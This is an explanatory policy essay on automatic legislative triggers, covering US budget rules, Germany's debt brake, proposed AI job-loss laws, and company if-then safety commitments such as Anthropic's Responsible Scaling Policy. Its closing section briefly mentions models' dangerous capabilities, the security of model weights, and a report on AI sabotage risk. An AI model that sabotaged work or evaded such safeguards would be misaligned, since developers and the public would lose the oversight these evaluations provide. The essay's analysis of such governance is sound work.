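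On November 12, 2025, Congress ended a 43-day government shutdown with a funding law that also set both PAYGO scorecards to zero. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* used CBO's ten-year figure, but on OMB's figures the law erased $4.44 trillion. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, proposed an amendment to delete the waiver, but House leaders did not schedule a vote on it. The funding law passed the Senate with exactly 60 votes, so any one of those senators could have blocked it by insisting on the PAYGO cuts, but that would have prolonged the shutdown.

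The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, argues that PAYGO has kept many unfunded bills from coming up. That is plausible but hard to check, because there is no record of bills that were never introduced. In *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*, the committee's president, Maya MacGuineas, proposed a "Super PAYGO" that would require $2 of savings for every $1 of cost. A larger requirement would not have helped in 2025, when the existing one was already more than twice the amount that could be cut. Fewer exemptions and a lower maximum cut would make the threat more believable.

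### Medicare's doctor-payment formula

Erasing a PAYGO balance removes it for good. Congress treated Medicare's formula for paying doctors differently, postponing cuts that then accumulated.

The formula, called the sustainable growth rate, dates from 1997. Officials compared all Medicare spending on doctors' services since April 1996 with a target that grew with fees, enrollment, the economy and changes in the law. If spending was over the target, the formula reduced fees in later years until the excess was recovered. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* notes that the adjustment for overspending could not lower fees by more than 7% in a year.

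Doctors took a 4.8% cut in 2002. Congress then passed 17 laws between 2003 and 2014 to prevent further cuts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015). The first also let officials raise the target, which wiped out the excess spending up to then. The fixes for 2004 to 2006 paid doctors more than the formula allowed without raising the target again, which added to a new excess that reached $41 billion by the end of 2006. Because of the 7% limit, doctors faced cuts of about 5% a year until at least 2015.

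In December 2006 Congress changed the method. It cancelled the 5% cut for 2007, but ordered officials to calculate the 2008 fee as if that cut had happened. On a fee of $100, the arithmetic was as follows:

- The formula set the 2007 fee at $95, but Medicare continued to pay $100.
- For 2008, the formula took another 5.3% from the $95 that no doctor had been paid, which gave about $90.
- The fee was therefore due to fall from $100 to about $90 at once, a cut of roughly 10%.

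The American Medical Association's *History of Medicare Conversion Factor Under the SGR* shows why a temporary fix was attractive. Freezing fees for 2007 would have cost $27 billion over ten years if they stayed at the higher level. The recorded cost was only about $3 billion because official estimates had to assume that fees would drop steeply in 2008. Congress had lowered the recorded cost by scheduling a cut it was unlikely to allow, much as Italian governments did with VAT increases.

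| Year | Cut due under the formula | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 4.8% | The cut took effect |
| 2007 | 5.0% | Fees frozen |
| January 2008 | 10.1% | Fees rose 0.5% |
| January 2010 | 21.3% | Fees frozen, then raised 2.2% from June |
| 2012 | 27.4% | Fees frozen |
| 2013 | 26.5% | Fees frozen |
| 2014 | 20.1% | Fees rose 0.5% |
| April 2015 | 21.2% | Congress repealed the formula |

The scheduled cuts shrank after 2012 because spending on doctors' services slowed, which also made repeal cheaper. The official cost of freezing fees for ten years fell from $273 billion in July 2012 to $138 billion seven months later. The Senate passed the repeal 92 to 8 on the eve of the 2015 cut, as the American Medical Association's *Medicare payment formula bites the dust* reported. The law added $142 billion to deficits over ten years, and Congress included a clause to keep that cost off the PAYGO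 scorecard.

The formula may still have held fees down. The updates from 2002 to 2014 raised them by only about 4% in total, before technical adjustments. Doctors who expected to lose a quarter of their fees had reason to welcome a freeze. But they had to lobby almost every year, and in June 2010 Congress acted so late that it had to restore their fees retroactively.

The 2015 law replaced the formula with fixed yearly updates, but Congress has continued to pass temporary fixes. It raised fees by 2.5% for 2026 only. When that increase expires at the end of December, payment rates for most doctors will fall by an average of 2.31%, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026). Congress may well intervene again.

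### Germany's debt brake

Germany protected its borrowing limit by putting it in the constitution. A 2009 amendment limited the federal government's structural deficit, which is the deficit adjusted for the business cycle, to 0.35% of GDP from 2016, or about €15 billion a year at 2024 GDP. It barred the states from running any structural deficit from 2020. Changing the rule takes two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments.

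The escape clause is easier to use. A majority of all Bundestag members can suspend the limit for a natural disaster or another emergency that is beyond the state's control and seriously strains its finances. Members must adopt a repayment plan at the same time. The Bundestag suspended the limit for 2020, 2021 and 2022, first because of the pandemic and then because of the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

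Early in 2022 the Bundestag took €60 billion in borrowing that it had approved for the pandemic in 2021, and that the government had not needed, and moved the right to borrow it into a climate fund for use in later years, when the borrowing limit might apply again. Members of the conservative opposition sued. On November 15, 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the transfer because the Bundestag had not adequately explained how climate spending would address the pandemic, had saved emergency borrowing for later years, and had amended the 2021 budget after 2021 was over.

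The ruling also cast doubt on energy subsidies that the government had financed in a similar way. In December 2023 the Bundestag declared an emergency for that year too, which made about €45 billion of borrowing lawful after the government had spent the money. The court had enforced the terms of the escape clause, but a majority of the Bundestag's members could still invoke it.

The governing coalition could not agree on another suspension. In November 2024 Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed his finance minister, Christian Lindner, who had refused to suspend the limit to pay for more aid to Ukraine. The coalition collapsed, and Germany held an early election in February 2025.

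The winner, Friedrich Merz, had campaigned as a defender of the debt brake, but soon agreed with the Social Democrats to loosen it. In the new Bundestag, the far-right AfD and the Left Party would hold 216 of the 630 seats, enough to block a constitutional amendment, so Merz brought the amendment to the outgoing Bundestag, which could sit until March 25. It passed on March 18 by 512 votes to 206, and the Bundesrat approved it three days later. The Greens, whose votes Merz needed, obtained €100 billion for the climate fund.

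Under the amendment, defense and some other security spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts toward the limit. The states together may run a structural deficit of 0.35% of GDP. The federal government may also borrow €500 billion for infrastructure and climate projects over 12 years, outside the limit.

The two-thirds requirement protected the rule better than a statute could have. It kept the rule in place for almost 16 years and forced Merz to bargain with a party outside his planned coalition. But it also made smaller corrections hard. In January 2024 the government's council of economic advisers proposed a higher limit when debt is low and a gradual return to the limit after an emergency, but neither change passed. Fourteen months later, fear that the United States would stop defending Europe led to a far larger change in less than three weeks.

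*The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* argues that when a law is hard to change, only a major revision is worth the effort, yet entrenchment encourages minor ones. The German amendment involved large sums but left the 0.35% formula for ordinary federal spending unchanged. An expert commission began work on a broader reform in September 2025. The governing parties and the Greens together won 413 seats, seven short of two-thirds, so they would need votes from the AfD or the Left Party to pass it.

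### Comparing the protections

| Protection | What makes cancelling costly | Does it also block correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rank | Opponents need an amendment, and courts can enforce the rule | Yes, unless the details are in an ordinary law |
| Supermajority rule | A minority can stop a repeal or waiver | Often, if that minority benefits from the flaw |
| Beneficiaries | Voters or companies would lose payments they already receive | It blocks cuts more than increases |
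| Money already paid in | Repeal may break a contract or look like theft | Yes, where a contract fixes the terms |
| Treaty duties | Other governments can object or retaliate | Usually, because the other parties must agree |

The Senate's 60-vote rule makes both good and bad provisions harder to repeal. It helps protect extended unemployment benefits, but it also protects the look-back test that can end them in the middle of a slump.

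Beneficiaries do little to protect a dormant trigger, because nobody receives anything from it yet. Most of the people it would help don't know they would benefit, while the companies it would tax know they would have to pay. A law that pays even a small amount from the start gives some voters a reason to protect it, but regular payments can still be cut. Alaska has sent residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker roughly halved it to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision.

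People who have paid into a program feel more strongly that they have a right to its benefits. Franklin Roosevelt said that workers' payroll taxes meant "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program", but legally he was wrong. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court let the government stop paying a man who had contributed for 19 years, because Congress had reserved the power to change the program. Canfield's residents also lost their county seat after paying for it.

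A contract protects a trigger better than a statute alone. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable after Congress withdrew accounting privileges that regulators had promised to buyers of failing savings and loan institutions. Congress could still change the law, but the government had to pay damages. The World Bank's pandemic bonds had stronger protection because investors had handed over their money before any outbreak and could not refuse to pay later. But the same contracts prevented the World Bank from relaxing the conditions on its own when they proved too slow.

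Treaties depend on how much the other parties want to enforce them. In November 2003 EU finance ministers suspended proceedings against France and Germany, which had exceeded the 3% deficit limit. The two countries were the largest economies in the euro area and had enough allies to block the penalties. In US courts, a later statute overrides an earlier treaty, although the country may still be in breach of its obligations abroad. The snapback of sanctions on Iran was stronger because it required no enforcement vote, but the Europeans could not update the old sanctions before they returned.

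Protecting a trigger is worthwhile only if the gain in its chance of survival outweighs any loss of fit. With the earlier illustrative numbers, an enacted trigger was worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.384. Suppose a supermajority rule raises the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.95 but lowers the fit from 0.6 to 0.5 by preventing corrections. The trigger is then worth slightly less, at 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.38.

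One way to avoid this trade-off is to delay changes instead of blocking them. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, a change in congressional pay cannot take effect until after the next House election. A similar rule for a trigger would let legislators fix a bad threshold in a calm year but not cancel the consequence in the week it is due to take effect. The rule would need constitutional status, because otherwise a majority could repeal it along with the trigger.

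Another option is to allow only amendments that further a law's purposes. In California, the legislature cannot amend a law that voters passed by initiative unless the initiative permits it. Proposition 103, a 1988 initiative that regulates insurance rates, lets two-thirds of each chamber amend it to "further its purposes". In 1995, the state's supreme court struck down the legislature's exemption of one type of insurance from the initiative's rate controls. A trigger law with such a clause could let legislators replace a faulty indicator but not abolish the measure, though judges would have to decide which kind of change a given amendment makes.

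## Triggers for AI job loss

In 2026, American politicians and AI companies proposed several triggers for AI job loss. None is law yet, so drafters can still fix weak conditions before anyone has to defend them against repeal.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

The most detailed proposal is H.R. 10044, which Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced with two colleagues on August 6, 2026. The House sent it to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and supporters will have to introduce it again.

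The bill would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, explains that each company would pay the larger of two amounts:

- 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes (tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes)
- 3% of what it receives for AI services, including certain dealings with related companies

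Suppose a company receives $10 billion for AI services and processes tokens worth $12 billion. The token amount is $240 million and the revenue amount is $300 million, so the company pays the larger, $300 million. If it also uses its models heavily in its own business and processes tokens worth $20 billion in total, the token amount rises to $400 million, and it pays that instead.

These rates apply while U-4 is 5% or less. Above 5%, both rates rise as U-4 rises. U-4 is the ordinary unemployment rate with discouraged workers added, who are people who want a job and have looked for one in the past year, but have stopped because they believe there is none for them.

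Only the increase depends on a trigger. The tax itself would start a year after enactment, whatever the unemployment rate, and all the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people full time for work such as child care and building homes. By the time unemployment rose, it would already have staff, grant recipients and workers with a reason to defend it, unlike a dormant program.

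Serena Booth, a computer scientist quoted in the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), argues that the bill's tax "will raise little revenue" if predictions of mass job loss are wrong. That is doubtful, because the revenue depends on how much AI people buy. If AI sales reached $500 billion a year, a 3% tax would raise about $15 billion even if unemployment stayed at 4%.

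Certification would be simple, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics already publishes U-4 every month. The weak point is the escape clause, which would let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. Unemployment of 12% might well count as one, so a Treasury secretary who opposed the higher rates could cancel them just as they were triggered. The drafters could guard against this by stating that high unemployment is not such an emergency, or by ending any suspension after 90 days unless Congress extends it.

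Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports that economists Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings object to a tax specifically on AI. They expect it to slow the adoption of AI and do far less than its supporters hope, and would prefer a broader reform of taxes on capital. Casar regards slower adoption as a benefit, because he wants the tax to offset the advantage companies now get from replacing a worker with a machine.

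### Three less detailed proposals

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, planned a bill with a higher threshold. It would start "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills*. Regulators, policymakers and the managers of grant and loan programs would then have to prioritize the effect of their decisions on jobs. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* lists six bills on AI and jobs that members of Congress introduced in the year to mid-March 2026, and Schatz's bill is not among them.

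The indicator is easy to read, but the condition needs a more exact definition. If unemployment averages 5.6%, 5.4% and 5.7% in three successive quarters, two quarters are above the threshold but not consecutive. The consequence is also weak, because an agency could announce that it was prioritizing jobs and change very little. A law that released a stated amount of money would be easier to enforce.

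Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an "AI Dividend" while running for the US House. Bores, in *AI Is Moving Fast*, lists three conditions, any one of which would be enough:

- a sustained decline in labor force participation, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one
- wage compression in the affected sectors
- a rapid rise in AI-driven productivity without matching job growth

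The government would then pay Americans directly and fund retraining and AI oversight. Bores wants the program to depend on "real-world conditions, not political discretion", but he doesn't give thresholds or say who would certify that they had been met. Someone would have to decide how long a decline must last to be "sustained" and which sectors AI has affected, so the program would still involve political discretion until those questions were settled in law.

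The government has to secure part of the funding before the trigger condition is met. Bores wants it to hold warrants in leading AI companies, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. A warrant to buy at $200 is worth little while the share trades at $100, but if the share reaches $500, the government can buy at $200 and gain $300. A company would grant warrants for much less before its shares rise. Bores similarly argues that demanding a stake is far harder once companies have captured the value.

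OpenAI published a list of policy ideas in April 2026 that included "adaptive safety nets". *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests first getting existing programs such as unemployment insurance and food assistance to work properly. The government would then define extra cash, training and wage insurance that would expand automatically "when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". OpenAI left the thresholds for others to define. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "early and exploratory", and OpenAI reported in June that it had received more than 400 responses.

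### Anthropic's three scenarios

In an economic framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) calls unemployment the "primary trigger" for policy, but most of the framework is a list of measures to consider in three scenarios.

| Scenario | Main proposals | What would be automatic |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% unemployment, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for companies that keep and redeploy workers | Nothing |
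| About 10% unemployment | Longer unemployment benefits, help for workers in the worst-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules to slow displacement | Longer unemployment benefits |
| Unemployment above its historical peaks | Lasting income support, possible taxes on AI use, possible basic income or public investment funds | Further extensions of unemployment benefits |

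Wage insurance replaces part of the pay workers lose if they have to take a lower-paying job. Anthropic says only that the government should "consider" making the benefit extensions automatic, and Congress would have to pass them first. Congress would also have to vote for everything else in the table, perhaps in the middle of the crisis.

The scenarios also leave wide gaps. An American recession with unemployment peaking at 7% or 8% would fall between the first and second scenarios. "Historical peaks" could mean 14.8%, the highest monthly rate since 1948, or about 25%, the estimated rate for 1933. Turning the framework into law would require replacing "historical peaks" with a number and probably adding several steps between 5% and 10%.

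Anthropic gives a good reason not to make some measures conditional. Investment accounts need time to grow. At 5% interest, $1,000 becomes about $2,650 in 20 years but only $1,280 in five, so accounts opened after mass job loss would do little for the people who had just lost work.

Some measures would also need a rule for ending them. Tax credits for keeping workers make sense in a temporary shock, but Anthropic warns that such measures could do harm if demand for human labor falls permanently, because they tie income more tightly to having a job. A law could end the credits after, say, three years unless employment had begun to recover.

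Anthropic has a financial interest in which scenario would trigger the taxes. The framework lists levies on AI use only as possible measures for the worst case, although the company writes that it is willing to pay its "fair share". *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further and suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models. H.R. 10044 would start at the same rate.

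### Testing the conditions

A drafter can test these conditions before any of them is enacted. The first column below shows figures for the United States in November 2026, most of them from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026). The other two columns show hypothetical cases, a recession and a slow decline. In the recession, unemployment averages 4.4%, 5.0%, 5.8%, 6.5% and 7.0% in successive quarters and then falls. In the slow decline, AI takes over work gradually for five years, and most of the people it displaces retire early, go back to school or give up looking for work.

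| | November 2026 | Recession at its worst | Slow decline after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.0% | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| Labor force participation | 61.8% | 61.3% | 58.8% |
| Discouraged workers | 0.44 million | 0.9 million | 0.9 million |
| U-4 | 4.3% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| Share of adults with a job | 59.3% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| Fewer people in work than in November 2026 | – | 6.4 million | 8.6 million |

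The U-4 figure for November is an estimate that assumes there were as many discouraged workers as in August, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the number at 441,000. The official U-4 rate was 4.6% in April, according to FRED's *Total Unemployed Plus Discouraged Workers* (2026). The last row assumes that the adult population stays the same.

The next table also includes one trigger that is not tied to AI. The U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* would turn on extended unemployment benefits in every state once the national unemployment rate met a test much like the Sahm rule.

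| Condition | November 2026 | Recession | Slow decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10044: U-4 above 5% | Not met | Met in the second quarter | Not met |
| Schatz: unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | Not met | Met at the end of the fourth quarter | Not met |
| Bores: participation, wages or productivity | Arguable | Arguable | Met, with almost any threshold for participation |
| OpenAI: AI-driven disruption above a threshold | Depends on the threshold | Not met, if officials can rule out AI | Met, if officials can show that AI is the cause |
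| Anthropic: unemployment of about 10% | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Senate benefits bill: unemployment up half a point | Not met | Met in the second quarter | Not met |

The slow decline puts more people out of work than the recession does, yet it meets none of the conditions based on unemployment. The unemployment rate counts jobless people only while they are looking for work, so it barely moves if they stop looking.

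U-4 is supposed to capture people who have stopped looking for work, but it includes very few of them. In August, 5.7 million Americans outside the labor force wanted a job, and U-4 included only the 441,000 discouraged workers among them. It also excludes anyone who has not looked for work in the past year. In the slow-decline scenario, U-4 would pass 5% if there were slightly more than 1 million discouraged workers instead of 0.9 million. Even then, it would be so close to the threshold that a tax rate rising gradually with U-4 would hardly change.

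A real decline might be even slower. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI gradually raises unemployment by two percentage points over 30 years and lowers labor force participation by four. If unemployment started at 4% and rose steadily, it would pass Schatz's 5.5% threshold after about 22 years. By then, participation would have fallen by almost three points.

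The recession raises the opposite problem, because H.R. 10044 would increase a tax on AI companies even if AI did not cause the downturn. The recession would also meet Schatz's condition, but only after a year, one quarter before unemployment peaked. The jobs program would be useful in any recession, but it is harder to justify funding it from one industry that had little to do with the job losses.

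Bores's conditions could detect the slow decline, but the figures for 2026 show how hard they would be to apply. Participation fell by half a point between January and August, to 61.6%, then rose to 61.8% by November. A law triggered by a half-point drop since January would have taken effect in late summer, but its condition would no longer have been met by November. That month, hourly wages were 3% higher than a year earlier, but prices had risen 3.7% (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Supporters could call this wage compression, and opponents could blame inflation.

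A smaller labor force does not necessarily mean that AI is displacing people. The American labor force shrank by 1 million in the year to November. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker points to near-zero net immigration, which means the country needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. An aging population also lowers participation. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, Berger (2026) doubts that the labor force is really shrinking yet and notes that the share of people of prime working age with a job was unchanged at 80.7%.

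The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would make a better indicator than the overall labor force participation rate. It falls whether people who lose their jobs keep looking for work or stop, and retirement hardly affects it. A law's provisions could take effect once this share has stayed at least two percentage points below its previous peak for a year. But this trigger would miss older workers who retire early because nobody will hire them, and young people who never find a first job, so the law would need separate thresholds for those groups.

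None of these indicators would show a decline in job quality. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, told the Senate that solo self-employment has grown disproportionately in occupations exposed to AI since early 2024. She cautioned that this does not prove AI is the cause. An employee who loses a $70,000 job and earns $30,000 as a freelancer still counts as employed, so only an indicator based on earnings would show the loss.

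### Whether the law has to show that AI is the cause

Some of these conditions refer to AI itself. OpenAI's condition requires "AI-driven" disruption, and Bores's plan starts "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", as quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*. Officials would therefore have to distinguish job losses caused by AI from those with other causes.

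Even honest employers' reports could miss layoffs that AI helped to cause. Suppose an accounting firm uses AI to cut its prices, and a rival that does not use AI loses clients and dismisses 50 people. The rival could truthfully report that it had replaced nobody with AI, although AI contributed to the layoffs.

Employers often have no layoff to report. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI’s Impact on US Workforce* quotes Palagashvili telling senators that trends among young workers in exposed occupations are "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs". Some of those slowdowns began before modern generative AI, which makes the cause even harder to identify.

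In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, one of two Senate bills that would collect better data on AI job loss. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*, employers covered by the bill would tell the Labor Department every quarter how many layoffs, new hires, retrained workers and unfilled positions were "substantially" due to AI. The department would publish the totals. Counting unfilled positions is a good idea because it could reveal some of the slower hiring that layoff figures miss.

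The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from two Republicans and two Democrats, would improve official forecasts of which occupations are at risk and the tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor. At a hearing in July 2026, the researcher Carol Rogers urged senators to set common definitions. Palagashvili recommended linking companies' survey answers to their hiring and wages, as the Office of Sen. Banks (2026) reported. That would let researchers compare companies that adopt AI with similar ones that do not, instead of relying on each employer's explanation. H.R. 10044 would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics an additional $20 million a year to study AI's effects, including lower pay and shorter hours.

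GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. A trigger would make employers' reports less reliable, because they would have money at stake. A company that wanted to avoid an AI tax could call its layoffs a reorganization, while one that wanted to impress investors could credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Because the word "substantially" is vague, an employer could defend either number if AI was one of several reasons for 40,000 layoffs and the main reason for 10,000.

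The United States has already tried limiting help to people who lost jobs for a particular reason. From 1962, Trade Adjustment Assistance offered training, longer benefits and, later, wage insurance to workers who lost their jobs because of international trade. It has been closed to anyone who lost a job after June 2022, because Congress let its authorization lapse. Dynan and colleagues expect such a program to be especially hard to administer for AI, which affects the whole economy. It may also be unfair, since two neighbors may lose similar jobs in the same month, one to AI and one to imports, and need the same help.

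A trigger for benefits should therefore usually not depend on why people lost their jobs. The Senate bill on extended benefits takes this approach. A false alarm about AI would do little damage under the bill, because the money would still go to people in a weak job market. Dynan and colleagues note that covering every laid-off worker would cost more and could have undesirable effects in thriving occupations. They suggest policymakers could instead look for signs of structural change, such as mass layoffs, falling employment in an occupation or large pay cuts for people who find new work.

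Drafters can also use the length of the slump to choose between temporary and lasting measures, without having to prove what caused it. A law could extend unemployment benefits as soon as unemployment rises by half a percentage point, but start wage insurance and longer retraining only if the share of prime-age people with a job is still two percentage points below its peak after two years. The extended benefits would suit the imaginary recession, and the wage insurance and retraining would suit the slow decline. A very long ordinary slump would trigger both, but by then many of the people who lost jobs would need retraining too.

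The cause of unemployment matters more when the consequence falls on AI companies, as it does in H.R. 10044, but that bill does not try to establish who caused the unemployment. A drafter who thinks this is unfair could keep the tax rate constant and have the jobs program save money in good years to spend in bad ones. AI companies would then pay according to their sales, and the trigger would affect only the timing of spending from the reserve.

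### Preparing before the effects are clear

Dynan and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their scenarios because they consider this exceedingly difficult. They see one important advantage in waiting: Congress could aim its policies at whatever problems had appeared. But collecting data takes time, and agreeing on a response takes longer. They point to the "China shock", the loss of American jobs to Chinese imports, where much of the policy debate began only after the damage had become deeply entrenched.

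One proposal is to start some policies now on a small scale, such as a modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance or modest government purchases of shares, because Congress could expand these faster than it could create new ones. Alternatively, Congress could enact automatic triggers that start adjustment assistance if unemployment stays above a threshold, and share purchases if capital's share of national income rises above a set level.

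Given the same uncertainty, GovAI warns that overreacting could waste resources and underpreparing could leave workers without support. The six bills it reviewed mostly collect data and support training. GovAI questions whether pilot projects, grants and tax credits could grow quickly enough if AI's effects came faster or were worse than those of earlier technologies. It recommends policies that the government can adjust and scale as the effects become clear, along with plans for a drastic change in the job market.

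A small program can be worth its cost even if the crisis is unlikely. Suppose it costs $1 billion a year to keep adjustment assistance running on a small scale, and this would avoid a delay that costs workers $30 billion in a crisis. The program pays for itself if the chance of a crisis is above about 3.3% a year. Dynan and colleagues think such insurance might not cost much, since trade and other technologies will continue to displace workers anyway, but they did not estimate the cost. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* promises $200 million for research, including trials of promising policies, which could help show what each policy is worth before Congress makes it automatic.

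The case for a trigger is weaker for share purchases. Capital's share of income would rise after AI companies had become very profitable, and their share prices would probably have risen earlier. If the government spends $10 billion when the companies are worth $1 trillion, it gets 1% of them. If it waits until they are worth $5 trillion, the same money buys 0.2%. Dynan and colleagues also warn that waiting for definite proof could rule out some policies, because the people who had gained most would be better able to block them. Congress would do better to buy a small stake early and use the trigger to decide when to start paying the returns to the public.

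## Triggers for AI safety measures

A trigger for AI job loss can use statistics that the government already collects, but no agency publishes monthly data on whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon. The companies that build the models are best placed to test for that, and the first triggers for AI safety measures were their promises about their own conduct.

### If-then commitments

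Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explained them in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute. Under such a commitment, if a model reaches a stated capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, the company delays the model's release or further development until the promised safeguards are ready.

He expected the idea to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Someone who thought the capability was a year away would expect important safeguards soon, and someone who thought it would never arrive would expect to pay for little more than testing. Any trigger law can win votes for the same reason.

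Karnofsky's main example is weapons advice. The tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person until they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. Once a model can do that, the company needs two safeguards:

- It can offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice.
- It must protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy, so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them.

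The company needs to protect the model against misuse and also secure its weights, because someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Testers can check the protection against misuse by trying to get dangerous advice out of the model. A company that cannot provide both safeguards should not release the model or even store it.

It is harder to find out whether a model has reached the tripwire. Karnofsky describes four kinds of test, from the most convincing to the most practical:

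1. Ask people without expertise to make the weapon, give some of them the model, and compare the results. Nobody could safely run this test.
2. Replace the weapon with a harmless task of similar difficulty, such as laboratory work on a pathogen that cannot spread between people. This is possible but slow and expensive.
3. Have a human expert play the part of a future model in a chat, then turn the conversations into a quick test.
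4. Ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

In 2024 companies tested models mostly by asking them questions. A model that answers badly is very unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, so these tests can show that it is well short of the tripwire. They can't show that a model has reached it, because even one that answers well may be unable to guide a beginner through the practical work.

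*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could realistically run within about a year. If a model passes one, the company should assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the capability being tested.

The same paper suggests six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for hacking, one for persuasion and one for automating AI research. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of causing more than $100 billion. He did not say how large those chances had to be. If they are 10% and 1%, the expected loss is $1 billion in both cases, and safeguards that removed the risk would be worth up to $1 billion.

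### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI researchers Williams and Freund. Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. If a model reached the next level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. The company defined level 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what models that powerful would require.

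Level 3 worked much as intended. Anthropic activated it in May 2025, when it could no longer make a strong case that its newest model posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing its staff to build better classifiers, and says the cost to the company was reasonable.

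The company also changed its rules. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated level 3, it amended a footnote so that level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

A harder case came in early 2026, over a threshold for models that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Congress did something similar in 1987, when it raised a deficit target it was about to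 miss. Still, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had decided that the old threshold did not require one.

Version 3.0 also dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept the level 3 protections as its own commitment, but stronger security, enough to stop most theft of model weights by governments, became a recommendation to the industry.

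### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic says the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available, so the results describe an older model.

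Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the US government became more interested in competitiveness and growth. Some of the higher safeguards may be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that found the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

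The main stated reason was competition. If Anthropic paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument has some force, but even the least careful company in a race can make it.

Williams and Freund describe another reason, which matters most for anyone drafting a trigger. Under the old policy, Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed a high threshold, and declaring that it had could have forced the company to pause, so it had an incentive not to. If its experts think there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, the company can defend either answer, but declaring the threshold crossed could cost it billions of dollars.

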